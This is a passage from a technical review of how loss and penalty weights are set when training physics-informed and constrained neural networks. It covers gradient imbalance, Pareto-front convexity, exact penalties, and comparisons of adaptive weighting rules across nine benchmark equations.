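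The fourth power from the previous section also creates a difference in scale between the equation term and the boundary term. A penalty weight can compensate for this difference, but not for the one between fast and slow waves within the equation term.

Both results are upper bounds, so they allow a large imbalance without proving that one occurs. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris therefore trained networks for several values of C and found that the imbalance grew with C. *Inverse-Dirichlet Weighting Enables Reliable Training of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (Maddu, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) derives a more general scaling law. If one term compares a function with its known values and another does the same for its m-th derivative, the derivative term influences an error of frequency k more strongly, by a factor of order k²ᵐ. For second derivatives, this is again the fourth power.

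Wang, Teng and Perdikaris ran a fuller test on the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves, on a square where the true solution is sin(πx)·sin(4πy). They trained a network with four hidden layers of 50 units for 40,000 steps, with equal weights on the two terms. By the end, the boundary term's gradients were close to zero in every layer, while the equation term's were much larger, and the network fitted the boundary values poorly. The Adam optimizer did not prevent this, because it rescales the gradient of the total loss rather than each term's gradient separately.

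The relative error was 15.7% according to the paper's text and 18.1% according to a figure caption. The discrepancy matters little, because the average error over ten random starts ranged from 8% to 31% across nine network sizes. Adjusting the boundary weight during training to balance the gradients reduced the error to 1.3%, which is good evidence that the imbalance caused much of the error.

For fluid in a box with a sliding lid, neither equal nor balanced weights on the loss terms gave a reasonable flow with the original network. Balanced weights worked only after the researchers changed what the network represents, so that every predicted flow was automatically incompressible.

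### Removing the derivatives from the loss

Basir and Senocak (2022), in *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tried to isolate the effect of scale by training the same network with two losses. Both were applied to a Poisson equation on a square, with the rapidly oscillating solution cos(15πx)·e^(−πy). One was the usual PINN loss. The other compared the network's output with the exact solution inside the square and on its boundary, so its two terms had the same unit and contained no derivatives. Both losses used 600 interior points and 600 boundary points.

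The network trained on the exact solution converged, while the PINN diverged. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, but the PINN loss prevented training from finding it. Basir and Senocak attribute the failure to the difference in scale between the two terms. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because replacing the equation term also removed its poor conditioning.

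Two of their other experiments are better evidence that scale matters, because they kept the equation term in the loss. Tuning the boundary weight by hand improved the PINN's predictions on a one-dimensional problem. On the square domain, an augmented Lagrangian method with one multiplier per boundary point converged to the correct solution.

### Terms learned at different speeds

*When and why PINNs fail to train* (Wang, Yu and Perdikaris, 2020) connects the size of the gradients to the speed of learning through the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that predicts how a small training step changes a network's outputs. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of the outputs at two training points, and it measures how strongly correcting one output changes the other.

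In a very wide network, this matrix hardly changes during training. The error along each of its eigenvectors therefore shrinks exponentially, with a fraction e^(−κt) of the initial error remaining after training time t, where κ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

For a PINN, one block of the matrix describes the boundary values and another describes the equation's violations. A block's average eigenvalue indicates how fast the network learns that term. Suppose every eigenvalue is 100 for the equation and 1 for the boundary, and ignore the interaction between the blocks. At training time t = 0.05, less than 1% of the equation's initial violation remains, compared with 95% of the initial boundary error.

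The ratio was about 100 in a Poisson problem with the solution sin(4πx). With equal weights, the relative error after 40,000 steps was 24%. Multiplying the boundary term by 100 reduced it to 0.16%. When the team tried fixed boundary weights from 1 to 500, the error fell steeply as the weight rose to about 100, then fluctuated. They also report that the boundary term sometimes has the larger eigenvalues, so always raising its weight would be a poor rule.

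The number of training points can act as a hidden weight. If the loss sums squared violations instead of averaging them, using 600 interior points and 2 boundary points gives the equation 300 times as much weight relative to the boundary conditions as averaging would.

The proof that the matrix stays constant covers a one-dimensional Poisson equation and a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained in infinitesimally small steps. In a five-layer network trained on a wave equation, the matrix changed early in training and then settled. Recomputing the loss weights from the matrix every 1,000 steps still reduced the error from 45% to 0.17%.

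Matching the average speeds of two terms does not remove the slow directions within either term. Wang, Yu and Perdikaris acknowledge that weights cannot directly make a network learn rapid oscillations faster, and Luo and colleagues argue that adaptive weighting does not resolve the underlying ill-conditioning.

### What a unit of violation is worth

Even if the terms have no units and their gradients are equally large, someone must still decide how much extra error is acceptable in return for a smaller violation. Suppose a lender can raise the accuracy of its credit decisions from 90% to 91% by letting the gap between men's and women's approval rates grow from one percentage point to three. Both quantities are in percentage points, but the lender still has to judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the wider gap.

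In the two-number example, balancing the gradients cannot settle this decision, because the weighted gradients can balance at every compromise strictly between (3, 2) and (2.5, 1.5). Each of these compromises minimises the weighted sum for some λ, and the weighted gradients cancel at that minimum. The balancing λ is 0.5 for a violation of 0.5 kg and 49.5 for a violation of 0.01 kg. A rule that keeps resetting λ to balance the gradients would stop at either point.

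Dividing each term by its range picks out a single compromise, but an arbitrary one. Along the Pareto front, the error runs from 0 to 0.5 and the squared violation from 0 to 1, so the rule sets λ to 0.5 and removes half the violation. If the data had favoured (4, 3), the ranges would have been 4.5 and 9, so λ would still have been 0.5 and 1.5 kg of a 3 kg excess would have remained.

A baker measuring flour for a loaf and a vet measuring a drug with a maximum safe dose of 4 kg for a herd of cattle could have identical data, units and networks and still need different compromises between accuracy and constraint satisfaction. Any normalisation computed only from the data, units and network must give them both the same loss weights, so it cannot be right for both.

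Maddu and colleagues write that the ratio of two weights "defines the relative importance of the two objectives during training". Their method sets the weights so that the terms' gradients have equal variance, which they present as a way to reduce bias. Giving the terms equal influence on training may well be a sensible default, but it is still a decision about their importance, and descriptions of weighting methods can obscure that.

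The choice of weights matters least in a physics-informed neural network (PINN) that solves a known equation, where the engineer can use whichever weights train best. If the equation is only approximate or the measurements are noisy, the loss terms usually cannot all reach zero, so the weights affect the answer.

Known measurement errors can sometimes be used to set the weight λ. If each mass has a standard error of 0.1 kg and the total has one of 0.01 kg, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, setting λ to (0.1/0.01)², or 100, gives the most probable masses. But the vet may care much more about avoiding an overdose than about finding the most probable masses. The lender's approval gap is a policy choice, so it has no measurement error from which to calculate a weight. The reward scores used to train language models have an arbitrary scale.

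A constraint level states the decision in the quantity's own units, for example that the total may exceed 4 kg by at most 0.01 kg. In the two-number example, any weight of at least 49.5 meets this limit. For a neural network, there is generally no formula for calculating the weight from the limit, and a suitable weight may not exist.

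## Is there always a penalty weight that gives the wanted solution?

If the error and the constraints are convex, a penalty weight that gives the wanted solution exists under mild conditions. Neural network training is not convex, so a suitable weight may not exist. This problem occurs when a fixed weight is applied to the constraint function itself. Penalizing the violation instead can avoid it, and it does not occur if one network can satisfy every term at once.

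### The convex case

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as in a bowl. Such a function is at its lowest value wherever its slope is zero.

In the two-number example, a penalty on the constraint function itself gives the loss

(y₁−3)² + (y₂−2)² + c(y₁+y₂)

The minimum is at y₁ = 3 − c/2 and y₂ = 2 − c/2, so the total is 5 − c. With c = 1, the minimum is (2.5, 1.5), which is exactly the constrained solution. The squared penalty from earlier sections only approaches this point as its weight grows.

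The value 1 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the lowest possible error falls as the limit loosens. If the total has to be s, the lowest error is (5−s)²/2. Raising the limit from 4 to 4.1 therefore reduces the lowest error from 0.5 to 0.405, or by about 1 per unit.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that, for convex problems, if Lagrange multipliers exist at the constrained solution, that solution also minimises the sum of the error and the constraints weighted by those multipliers. The proof assumes that the error and the inequality constraints are differentiable and convex, and that the equality constraints are linear apart from a constant. The allowed inputs must also form a convex set with the solution in its interior.

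The wanted solution need not be the only minimiser of the weighted sum. Suppose the task is to minimise −x between 0 and 2, subject to x ≤ 1. The multiplier is 1, so the weighted sum is −x + x, which is zero everywhere, and gradient descent stays wherever it starts. A strictly convex error, such as the squared distance above, rules out multiple minimisers.

For a neural network, the result requires convexity in the parameters. Degrave and Korshunova (2021) warn in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* that a loss convex in the network's outputs is not enough. The squared error, for example, is convex in the outputs, but the outputs depend on the parameters in a complicated way.

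### A counterexample with one variable

Ramirez and colleagues adapt an example from Degrave and Korshunova in which no penalty weight gives the wanted solution. The task is to minimise the error cos x subject to the constraint sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and ε is the constraint level.

When ε = 0.5, the wanted solution is x = π/6, the largest x that the limit allows, because the error falls as x rises. The error there is 0.866. The weighted sum is cos x + c sin x, and the table gives its value at the wanted solution and at both ends of the interval.

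| Weight c | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = π/6 | Value at x = π/2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | π/2 |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.577 | π/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | 0 and π/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |

Every weight below 1 gives π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.5. Weights above 1 give 0, where sin x is 0.5 below the limit but the error rises to 1. The Lagrange multiplier at the wanted solution, π/6, is 0.577, but with this weight π/6 maximizes the weighted sum over the whole interval.

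Gradient descent does not always find the end with the lower loss. It moves to 0 if tan x is less than c at the starting point, and to π/2 if tan x is greater. Changing the weight moves the dividing point, but gradient descent still ends at 0 or π/2. Degrave and Korshunova describe the same behaviour in their own example and note that people rarely plot the two losses against each other during training. Someone who watches only the total loss may conclude that the result is very sensitive to the weight and that the weight needs more tuning.

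### What weights and limits can reach

We can explain the difference between the two examples by plotting the achievable outcomes with the constraint function on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −c. Minimising the weighted sum means moving this line as far to the lower left as possible while it still touches an achievable outcome.

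In the two-number example, the front is the curve (5−s)²/2, which sags towards the lower left. The line touches the curve where their slopes match, and changing the weight can move that point anywhere along the curve. In the cosine example, the front is a quarter circle that bulges towards the upper right, so the last point the line touches is always one of the two ends. In general, a weighted sum reaches only points on the convex envelope of the outcomes, the boundary formed by a string pulled tight around them from the lower left.

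A stated limit instead excludes every outcome to the right of a vertical line, and the solution is the lowest outcome that remains. To reach a particular Pareto-optimal point, the engineer sets the limit to that point's value of the constraint function. No other outcome within this limit can have a lower error, because the point would then not be Pareto-optimal. Every point on the front is therefore a solution for some limit, whatever the shape of the front. Whether training finds that solution is a separate problem, which a later section covers.

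Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted term instead of the sum, also removes the restriction to the convex envelope. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) gives this as an advantage of the method. In the cosine example, the larger of cos x and 1.73 sin x is smallest at π/6. However, the weight 1.73 is the ratio of the error to the constraint function at the solution, so an engineer who knows only the limit still has to search for it.

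For a network, the shape of the front matters more than the shape of the loss, because a non-convex loss does not always produce a concave front. If the engineer replaces y₁ in the two-number example with u³ and trains u, the loss is no longer convex in u. But the achievable outcomes are the same as before, so each weight still selects the same solution. *SURF* (2026) proves more generally that if an invertible change of variables makes every objective strongly convex, sweeping the weights reaches the entire front.

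### Averages over many inputs

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that choosing randomly between networks makes any front convex. Suppose one network gives x = 0, another gives x = π/2, and the one to use is chosen by coin toss. The limited quantity, sin x, then averages 0.5, which meets the limit, and the error, cos x, also averages 0.5, which is lower than the error at x = π/6. But half of the outputs exceed the limit by 0.5, which would be unacceptable for a drug dose.

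A flexible network can achieve the same without a coin by outputting 0 for half of its inputs and π/2 for the other half. This is the idea behind a result in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) about the duality gap. For any weight c, subtracting c times the limit from the minimum of the weighted sum gives a lower bound on the error that the limit allows. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest allowed error and the highest such bound. In the one-variable problem, the highest bound is 0.5, at c = 1, and the lowest allowed error is 0.866, so the gap is 0.366. If the limit applies to the average over many inputs, the lowest allowed error is also 0.5 and the gap is zero.

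The proof covers non-convex losses, but it requires that no single input have positive probability and that the available functions be free to behave differently on different inputs. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) extends the result to parametrised functions, such as neural networks, if they are expressive enough.

A zero gap does not guarantee that some weight gives the wanted solution. With c = 1, outputs of 0 and π/2 have the same weighted sum, so a network that gives π/2 for every input has the same loss as one that gives 0 for half the inputs and π/2 for the rest, although only the second meets the limit. The result also does not help if the limit applies to each input separately, because the problem for each input is then the original one-variable problem.

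### Penalties on the violation

A penalty on the violation can still work in the counterexample. With a squared penalty, the loss is cos x + λ × max(0, sin x − 0.5)². The minimum is still at π/2 for λ = 1, but it moves to sin x = 0.531 for λ = 10 and sin x = 0.503 for λ = 100. As λ grows, the minimum approaches π/6, although the front is as concave as before. The penalty now bends sharply upwards beyond the limit, so outcomes with equal loss no longer lie on a straight line.

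An absolute penalty reaches the wanted solution at a finite weight. The loss is cos x + c × max(0, sin x − 0.5), which is 0.866 at π/6 and 0.5c at π/2. The loss is concave between these points, so its minimum on that interval is at one of the two ends. Below π/6, the loss falls as x rises. The minimum is therefore exactly at π/6 for every c above 1.73. Optimisation textbooks call this an exact penalty. Under standard conditions, any weight above the largest Lagrange multiplier makes the constrained solution a local minimum. The multiplier in this example is 0.577, but the weight must exceed three times that value before the loss is lower at π/6 than at π/2.

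The exact penalty has a kink at the solution. With c = 2, the slope jumps from −0.5 just below π/6 to 1.23 just above it. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate keeps stepping back and forth across the kink, so the learning rate has to shrink for the iterates to settle. The squared penalty has no kink, but it leaves a small constraint violation and becomes badly conditioned as its weight grows.

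Both penalties also leave π/2 as a local minimum. With the squared penalty and λ = 10, gradient descent still ends there if it starts within about 0.1 of π/2. So a suitable weight makes the wanted solution the best one but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

A PINN's equation term already measures the violation. If the network can satisfy the equation, the violation at the minimum of the loss approaches zero as the weight grows, whatever the shape of the Pareto front. Training with a fixed weight can still miss a compromise on a concave part of the front, which an engineer might want if the equation is only approximate.

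### When every term can reach zero

If one network can minimise every loss term at once, the Pareto front is a single point, and any positive weights select it. Hu and colleagues note that this holds for any network with enough capacity to fit all its tasks. For a PINN, the loss terms must also be consistent. A known equation with exact data meets this condition, yet changing a PINN's loss weights usually changes the result.

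Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (*Data vs. Physics*, 2021) varied the balance between the data and physics terms for the diffusion equation and the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They define the apparent Pareto front as the set of loss values that gradient-based training can achieve. The system's length and time scales, its coefficients and the size of the domain rescale the terms of the loss, and the weights can compensate for this. Changing these parameters could also shift the apparent front and make parts of it locally convex, and a wider range of weights then led to successful training.

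Rescaling alone cannot explain the new convex sections. Multiplying a whole term by a constant only stretches one axis of the plot, which cannot make a concave curve convex. The parameters probably also changed which outcomes the network and its training could reach.

Local minima are one reason why training may miss the common solution. A pendulum that starts close to its upright balance point should swing down, but a network can instead predict that it stays upright. This prediction satisfies the equation of motion after the first moment because the upright position is a fixed point, a state that the system never leaves on its own. *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (Rohrhofer et al., 2023) finds that fixed points create local optima in the physics loss. If the system starts near a fixed point or the simulation covers a long time, these optima can even have a lower loss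 than the optimum for the desired solution. Changing the penalty weight may then move training from one optimum to another, which looks like a trade-off between data and physics even though the correct solution satisfies both.

Inaccurate data create a real trade-off. In *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026) compared accurate and inaccurate data using a version of the Burgers equation, a simple model of flow, with a known exact solution. They trained a PINN on four data points and varied the weight between the equation and the data. Three sets of data came from numerical simulations on grids of 81, 641 and 7,121 points, and a fourth from the exact solution.

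With the coarsest grid, the data had a mean squared error of 0.084. Once the data term had fallen to about 10⁻³, increasing the weight on the data no longer improved the fit, and the violation of the equation was much larger at that point. With the finest grid, the data term fell to about 10⁻¹¹, and the front was almost the same as with exact data.

Even with exact data, the front was elbow-shaped instead of a single point. The exact data did not conflict with the equation, so this front must come from the limits of the network and its training. A better optimiser or a larger network may then help more than a different weight. Neither can remove the conflict between the coarsest data and the equation, so the engineer has to decide how far to trust the measurements.

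### How common are concave fronts?

*PINNverse* (2025), which uses constraints to train PINNs on noisy data, states that the Pareto fronts of neural networks typically mix convex and concave stretches. Degrave and Korshunova say the same about most applications, but they offer no data and argue that nobody can map the front of a practical network.

Hu and colleagues report the clearest failure on real data. They predicted the torques of three parts of a robot arm with a linear network whose hidden layer had a single unit, so all three predictions had to be multiples of the same number. They trained the network 100,000 times, weighting the three errors randomly each time. The solutions clustered where the network did well on one or two of the torques, and none fell in a large region of balanced solutions. Two methods that combine the gradients at every training step found solutions in that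 region.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, with one hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some targets can be flipped so that no two of the best linear predictions are negatively correlated. If no choice of signs achieves this, weighted sums miss part of the front, under mild assumptions about its shape. For randomly drawn targets, the chance of meeting the condition falls rapidly as the number of tasks grows. But the theory covers only linear networks whose hidden layer has either one unit or one fewer unit than there are tasks. Hu and colleagues cite several studies of modern networks in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat specialised methods, and they call for a new theory to explain why.

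*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares weighted sums with a method that can also reach concave stretches of the front. In its fairness problem, one network edits another to reduce bias in predictions from census data. The two methods gave similar fronts, although weighted sums needed more trial weights to cover theirs. On this task, weighted sums do not seem to have missed much of the front because of concavity.

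A gap between the results of neighbouring weights is weak evidence of a concave front. In the experiment where Ramirez and colleagues required an average probability of at least 70% for class 0, a weight of 1 gave 54% and the next weight they tried, 2.15, gave at least 75%. They acknowledge that a weight in between might well reach the target. *PINNverse* explains why such jumps can also occur on convex fronts. The effect of a weight depends on the front's curvature. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes, so a tiny change in the weight moves the solution a long way.

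An engineer can investigate a gap by training with a limit on constraint violation set inside it, then comparing the result with the straight line between the outcomes on either side. A convex front never rises above this line. In the cosine example, a limit of 0.5 gives an error of 0.866, while the line is at 0.5, so the front is concave there. For a real network, a point above the line could also mean that the constrained run had not converged. Repeating the run from several starting points helps to check this before concluding that penalty weights cannot reach the gap.

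## How are the penalty weights chosen in practice?

The simplest way to find a suitable penalty weight, when one exists, is to train the network with one value after another until the result is acceptable, which can take many full training runs. Automatic rules avoid most of these runs by calculating the weights from the losses or their gradients. But the usual rules do not use the required constraint level, so the trained network may still fail to meet it.

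Chou and colleagues note that many PINN studies sum the loss terms without explicit weights or give few details about the weights, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Searching by hand

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate how much effort a manual search takes with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. At most 50% of the network's connections may be active, and the search stops once the result is within one percentage point of 50%. The penalty is c times the density, the share of active connections.

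They first trained with c = 0.001 and c = 1, which gave densities on either side of the target. They then bisected, setting each new c to the geometric mean of the closest values that had given too high and too low a density.

| Run | c | Density | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
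| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

Each run took about eight minutes, so the search took about an hour. The same search would take six weeks for a network that takes a week to train, even with the first two runs in parallel, because each later run depends on earlier results. Bisection also fails if the density jumps past the target, which can happen where the Pareto front is concave.

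A sweep instead tries a preset list of values, and all its runs can happen in parallel. But each additional weight multiplies the number of runs, so trying ten values for each of three weights takes 1,000 runs. Maddu and colleagues say such searches require too much computation to be practical for large networks. Ramirez and colleagues add that a weight may work for one network or task but fail on another, so a new project often needs a new search.

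### Dividing each term by its own size

The automatic rule that needs the least computation divides each term by its value at the start of training, so that every term starts at 1. In the two-number example, the starting point (0, 0) has an error of 13 and a squared violation of 16. The rule sets λ to 13/16, or 0.81, and the sum of the two numbers at the minimum exceeds 4 by 0.38. Starting from (3, 3) gives an error of 1 and a squared violation of 4, so λ is 0.25 and the excess is 0.67. A network's starting parameters are usually random, so they are a poor basis for deciding how closely the network should satisfy a constraint.

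*Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) divides each term by its loss in an earlier training run, which better reflects how small the term can become. *Reliability-Aware Hard--Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (2026) divides each term by a running average of its recent losses, scales the resulting weights to average 1, and limits each weight to between 0.2 and 5. The largest weight is therefore at most 25 times the smallest, however much the losses differ.

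A term with a large loss may still have little influence on training. *D2ML* (2026) trains one network on data from three stages of drug screening. One stage contributed most of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient lengths in the part of the network that all three stages share. Dividing by the loss would reduce this stage's influence further.

### Estimating the noise

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla gave the weights a statistical meaning in 2018. Their method treats each loss term as a likelihood. It assumes, for example, that each measurement equals the network's prediction plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of the data is then

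loss = Σ [Lᵢ/(2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ]

where Lᵢ is the mean squared error of term i. Training adjusts each σᵢ along with the network's parameters. A noisy term gets a large σᵢ and therefore a small weight, and the logarithm keeps σᵢ from growing without limit.

For a given Lᵢ, the best σᵢ² is Lᵢ itself, so the weight settles at 1/(2Lᵢ), which again amounts to dividing by the current loss. With each σᵢ² kept at its best value, training minimises half the sum of the logarithms of the losses. This is reasonable when the noise keeps every Lᵢ well above zero.

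A constraint violation is usually not measurement noise, and it can reach zero. In the two-number example, the logarithm of the error plus the logarithm of the squared violation has no minimum, because it falls without limit as the numbers approach either (3, 2), where the error is zero, or any pair that adds up to 4. Training may therefore ignore the constraint or satisfy it exactly, depending on the starting point.

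*Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) cites this kind of uncertainty as a reason for adaptive weights in PINNs, but a known equation with exact boundary values has no noise to estimate. According to *Focus on What Matters* (2026), a paper on reconstructing fetal ultrasound images, the method can be sensitive to its initial values even in ordinary multi-task learning.

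### Balancing the gradients

Gradient-norm rules give larger weights to terms with small gradients. In 2020, Wang, Teng and Perdikaris introduced the rule for PINNs that produced the improvement on the Helmholtz equation described earlier. It fixes the weight of the equation term at 1 and calculates a target weight for every other term. The target is the largest absolute component of the equation term's gradient divided by the mean absolute component of the other term's gradient. Because the targets fluctuate, each new weight is 10% of the old weight plus 90% of the target.

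Wang, Sankaran and colleagues revised the 2020 rule in 2023 to give every term its own adaptive weight. As von Bargen and colleagues describe it, the target for each weight is the average length of all the gradients divided by the length of that term's own gradient, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The new weight is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the target. Both versions set α = 0.9, but α multiplies the target in the 2020 rule and the old weight in the 2023 rule. Someone who copies the value without checking the formula may get much faster or slower updates than intended.

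The following table shows one step of the 2023 rule for a network with two parameters. Both weights start at 1, and the average gradient length is 13.

| | Equation term | Boundary term |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (24, 7) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Gradient length | 25 | 1 |
| Target weight | 13/25 = 0.52 | 13/1 = 13 |
| New weight | 0.9 + 0.052 = 0.952 | 0.9 + 1.3 = 2.2 |
| Length of weighted gradient | 23.8 | 2.2 |

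The ratio between the lengths of the two weighted gradients falls from 25 to about 11. If the gradients stayed the same, the weights would approach their targets and both weighted gradients would approach a length of 13. The weights would take 22 updates to close 90% of the gap to their targets, or 22,000 training steps if they change every 1,000 steps.

For the same gradients, the 2020 rule gives the boundary term a target of 24/0.7, or 34.3, and a new weight of 31.0. The weighted boundary gradient is now longer than the equation's. Even if both gradients were (24, 7), the target would be 1.55, because the rule divides the largest component of the equation's gradient by the mean component of the boundary gradient. In a large network, most components may be much smaller than the largest, so the rule can strongly favour the boundary term.

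Maddu and colleagues intended to equalise the variances of the gradients' components, but the formula in their 2021 paper overcorrects. It sets each term's weight to the largest variance divided by the term's own variance. Multiplying a gradient by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. Variances of 100 and 1 therefore give weights of 1 and 100, and the weighted variances are 100 and 10,000. Using the square root of the ratio as the weight would make the variances equal.

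GradNorm, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2018 for multi-task learning, also accounts for each term's progress. It divides each loss by its initial value, so a larger ratio means slower progress. If one loss is at 10% of its initial value and another is at 50%, then with GradNorm's exponent set to 1, the target length for the slower term's weighted gradient is five times the other's. With an exponent of 0, the target lengths are equal. A separate gradient step adjusts the weights to bring the gradients closer to these targets. The software package jaxpi also uses the name "gradnorm" for the 2023 rule, so "GradNorm" in a paper may refer to either method.

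### Limits on the automatic weights

Adaptive rules still have settings that someone must choose. *Stabilized Adaptive Loss and Residual-Based Collocation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) weights each loss term by its smoothed gradient length raised to a negative power. An exponent of zero gives equal weights, and an exponent of −1 balances the gradients fully. A minimum weight keeps every constraint in the loss.

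*Overcoming the Limits of Finite Difference Method* (2026) restricts the weights more tightly. For a one-dimensional heat problem, it keeps the equation's weight between 50 and 500 and the boundary and initial weights between 0.1 and 10. The equation's weight is therefore at least five times each of the others, whatever the gradients. If the equation already had the longest gradient, the balancing rule would give it a smaller weight than these limits allow.

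Changing the penalty weights during training can also interfere with the optimiser. Quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS choose each step length by a line search, which compares the loss at several points and assumes that the loss function stays the same. *Inherent Failure Modes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Buoyancy-Driven Flow* updates its weights every 10 steps, so its adaptive experiments use only Adam. This is a drawback, given the large gains from quasi-Newton training described earlier. Updating the weights less often, or fixing them before the quasi-Newton stage, would avoid most of the conflict.

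### Following each term's progress

Other rules use only the recent loss values, so they need no separate gradient for each term. SoftAdapt, which Heydari, Thompson and Mehmood proposed in 2019, subtracts each term's previous loss from its current loss. It multiplies the difference by a setting T, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all terms to get the term's weight. A term whose loss has fallen less, or has risen, gets a larger weight.

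Suppose one loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90 while another rises from 0.010 to 0.011. With T = 1, SoftAdapt gives them weights of 0.475 and 0.525. The weights are almost equal, even though the first loss improved by 10% and the second worsened by 10%, because SoftAdapt compares absolute changes. Once all the losses are small, it gives them nearly equal weights unless T is very large.

Bischof and Kraus's ReLoBRaLo (relative loss balancing with random lookback) instead uses the ratios of current to previous loss, which are 0.9 and 1.1 in the same example. It divides them by a setting T, takes exponentials, and scales the results to average 1, which gives weights of 0.24 and 1.76 when T = 0.1. It then averages these weights with earlier ones. At random steps, it replaces the earlier weights with weights based on how the current losses compare with those at the start of training, so a term whose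 loss has fallen little overall can regain weight.

### Weights for individual points

A PINN may satisfy its equation almost everywhere but violate it badly in a small region. Per-point methods therefore give each training point its own weight. *OpenPINN/PINO* (2026) distinguishes between weights that the network learns and weights computed from the size of each violation. For time-dependent problems, it also describes causal weighting, which reduces the weight of later times until the network has learned the earlier ones.

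Gradient descent would shrink the penalty weights towards zero if it adjusted them to lower the loss, as it does the network's parameters. Trainable per-point weights therefore usually move in the direction that raises the loss. In the simplest version, each weight grows at every step by a small multiple of the squared violation at its point, so a violation of 0.1 raises the weight 100 times as fast as a violation of 0.01. Lagrange multipliers grow in a similar way, but in response to violations of a stated limit.

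Von Bargen and colleagues tested vRBA, which calculates a weight for each point from its violation and can use it either in the loss or to choose new training points. Each step keeps 99.9% of the old weight and adds at most 0.01, so no weight can exceed 10. On all nine equations, the median error was higher with vRBA than with ordinary random points. However, the settings came from the method's original paper, and the comparison used the SOAP optimiser, whereas earlier studies found better results for such adaptive methods with other optimisers, notably Adam.

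### Five ways of weighting on nine equations

Von Bargen and colleagues also compared four adaptive rules against fixed weights, keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. They used the plain network from their optimiser tests and trained it with SOAP alone, from ten random starts for each equation. The table gives the median relative errors.

| Equation | 2023 gradient rule | Fixed weights | GradNorm (2018) | ReLoBRaLo | SoftAdapt |
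|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 7.9×10⁻⁵ | 9.2×10⁻⁴ | 9.1×10⁻⁴ | 1.6×10⁻³ | 4.2×10⁻² |
| Poisson | 2.9×10⁻⁵ | 3.0×10⁻⁵ | 3.2×10⁻⁵ | 3.6×10⁻⁵ | 6.4×10⁻⁵ |
| Burgers | 7.2×10⁻⁶ | 1.04×10⁻⁵ | 1.00×10⁻⁵ | 1.02×10⁻⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁵ |
| Ginzburg–Landau | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.18 |
| Rayleigh–Taylor | 0.0168 | 0.0187 | 0.0173 | 0.0169 | 0.0192 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
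| Allen–Cahn | 3.5×10⁻⁵ | 3.3×10⁻⁵ | 3.6×10⁻⁵ | 1.8×10⁻⁴ | 2.5×10⁻⁴ |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 4.5×10⁻⁴ | 4.4×10⁻⁴ | 6.3 | 5.1×10⁻⁴ | 1.1×10⁻³ |
| Heat | 3.9×10⁻⁴ | 3.7×10⁻⁴ | 3.6×10⁻⁴ | 3.5×10⁻⁴ | 3.5×10⁻⁴ |

The 2023 gradient rule had the lowest median error on five equations, fixed weights had the lowest on three, and SoftAdapt had the lowest on one. SoftAdapt failed on the wave and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations, and GradNorm failed on Korteweg–de Vries, where its median error was more than six times the size of the solution.

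The gradient rule's number of wins overstates how well it performed. It reduced the error by a factor of 12 on the wave equation, but its lead over fixed weights on the Poisson equation was much smaller than the variation between random starts. On Rayleigh–Taylor, the best and worst methods differed by less than the uncertainty in the reference solution, which is about 0.0045. On the heat equation, the gradient rule had the highest error.

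Six of the nine networks also satisfied periodic boundary conditions by construction, which left fewer penalty terms to balance. Weighting might matter more for a network that enforces every condition with a penalty.

The adaptive rules add little training time compared with a manual search. On eight equations, they took at most 8% longer than fixed weights. On Rayleigh–Taylor, the gradient rule took 12% longer and GradNorm 33% longer, whereas trying even one more fixed weight would have doubled the training time. The gradient rule therefore seems a sensible first choice for a PINN that solves a known equation, with equal weights as a check.

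### Plain weighted sums in multi-task learning

Research on networks that learn several tasks had already raised doubts about complicated balancing methods. In 2022, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, matched or beat specialised multi-task optimisers. The same year, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues found that such optimisers did no better than weighted sums with well-tuned weights. Some of these optimisers change the direction of the combined gradient as well as the loss weights.

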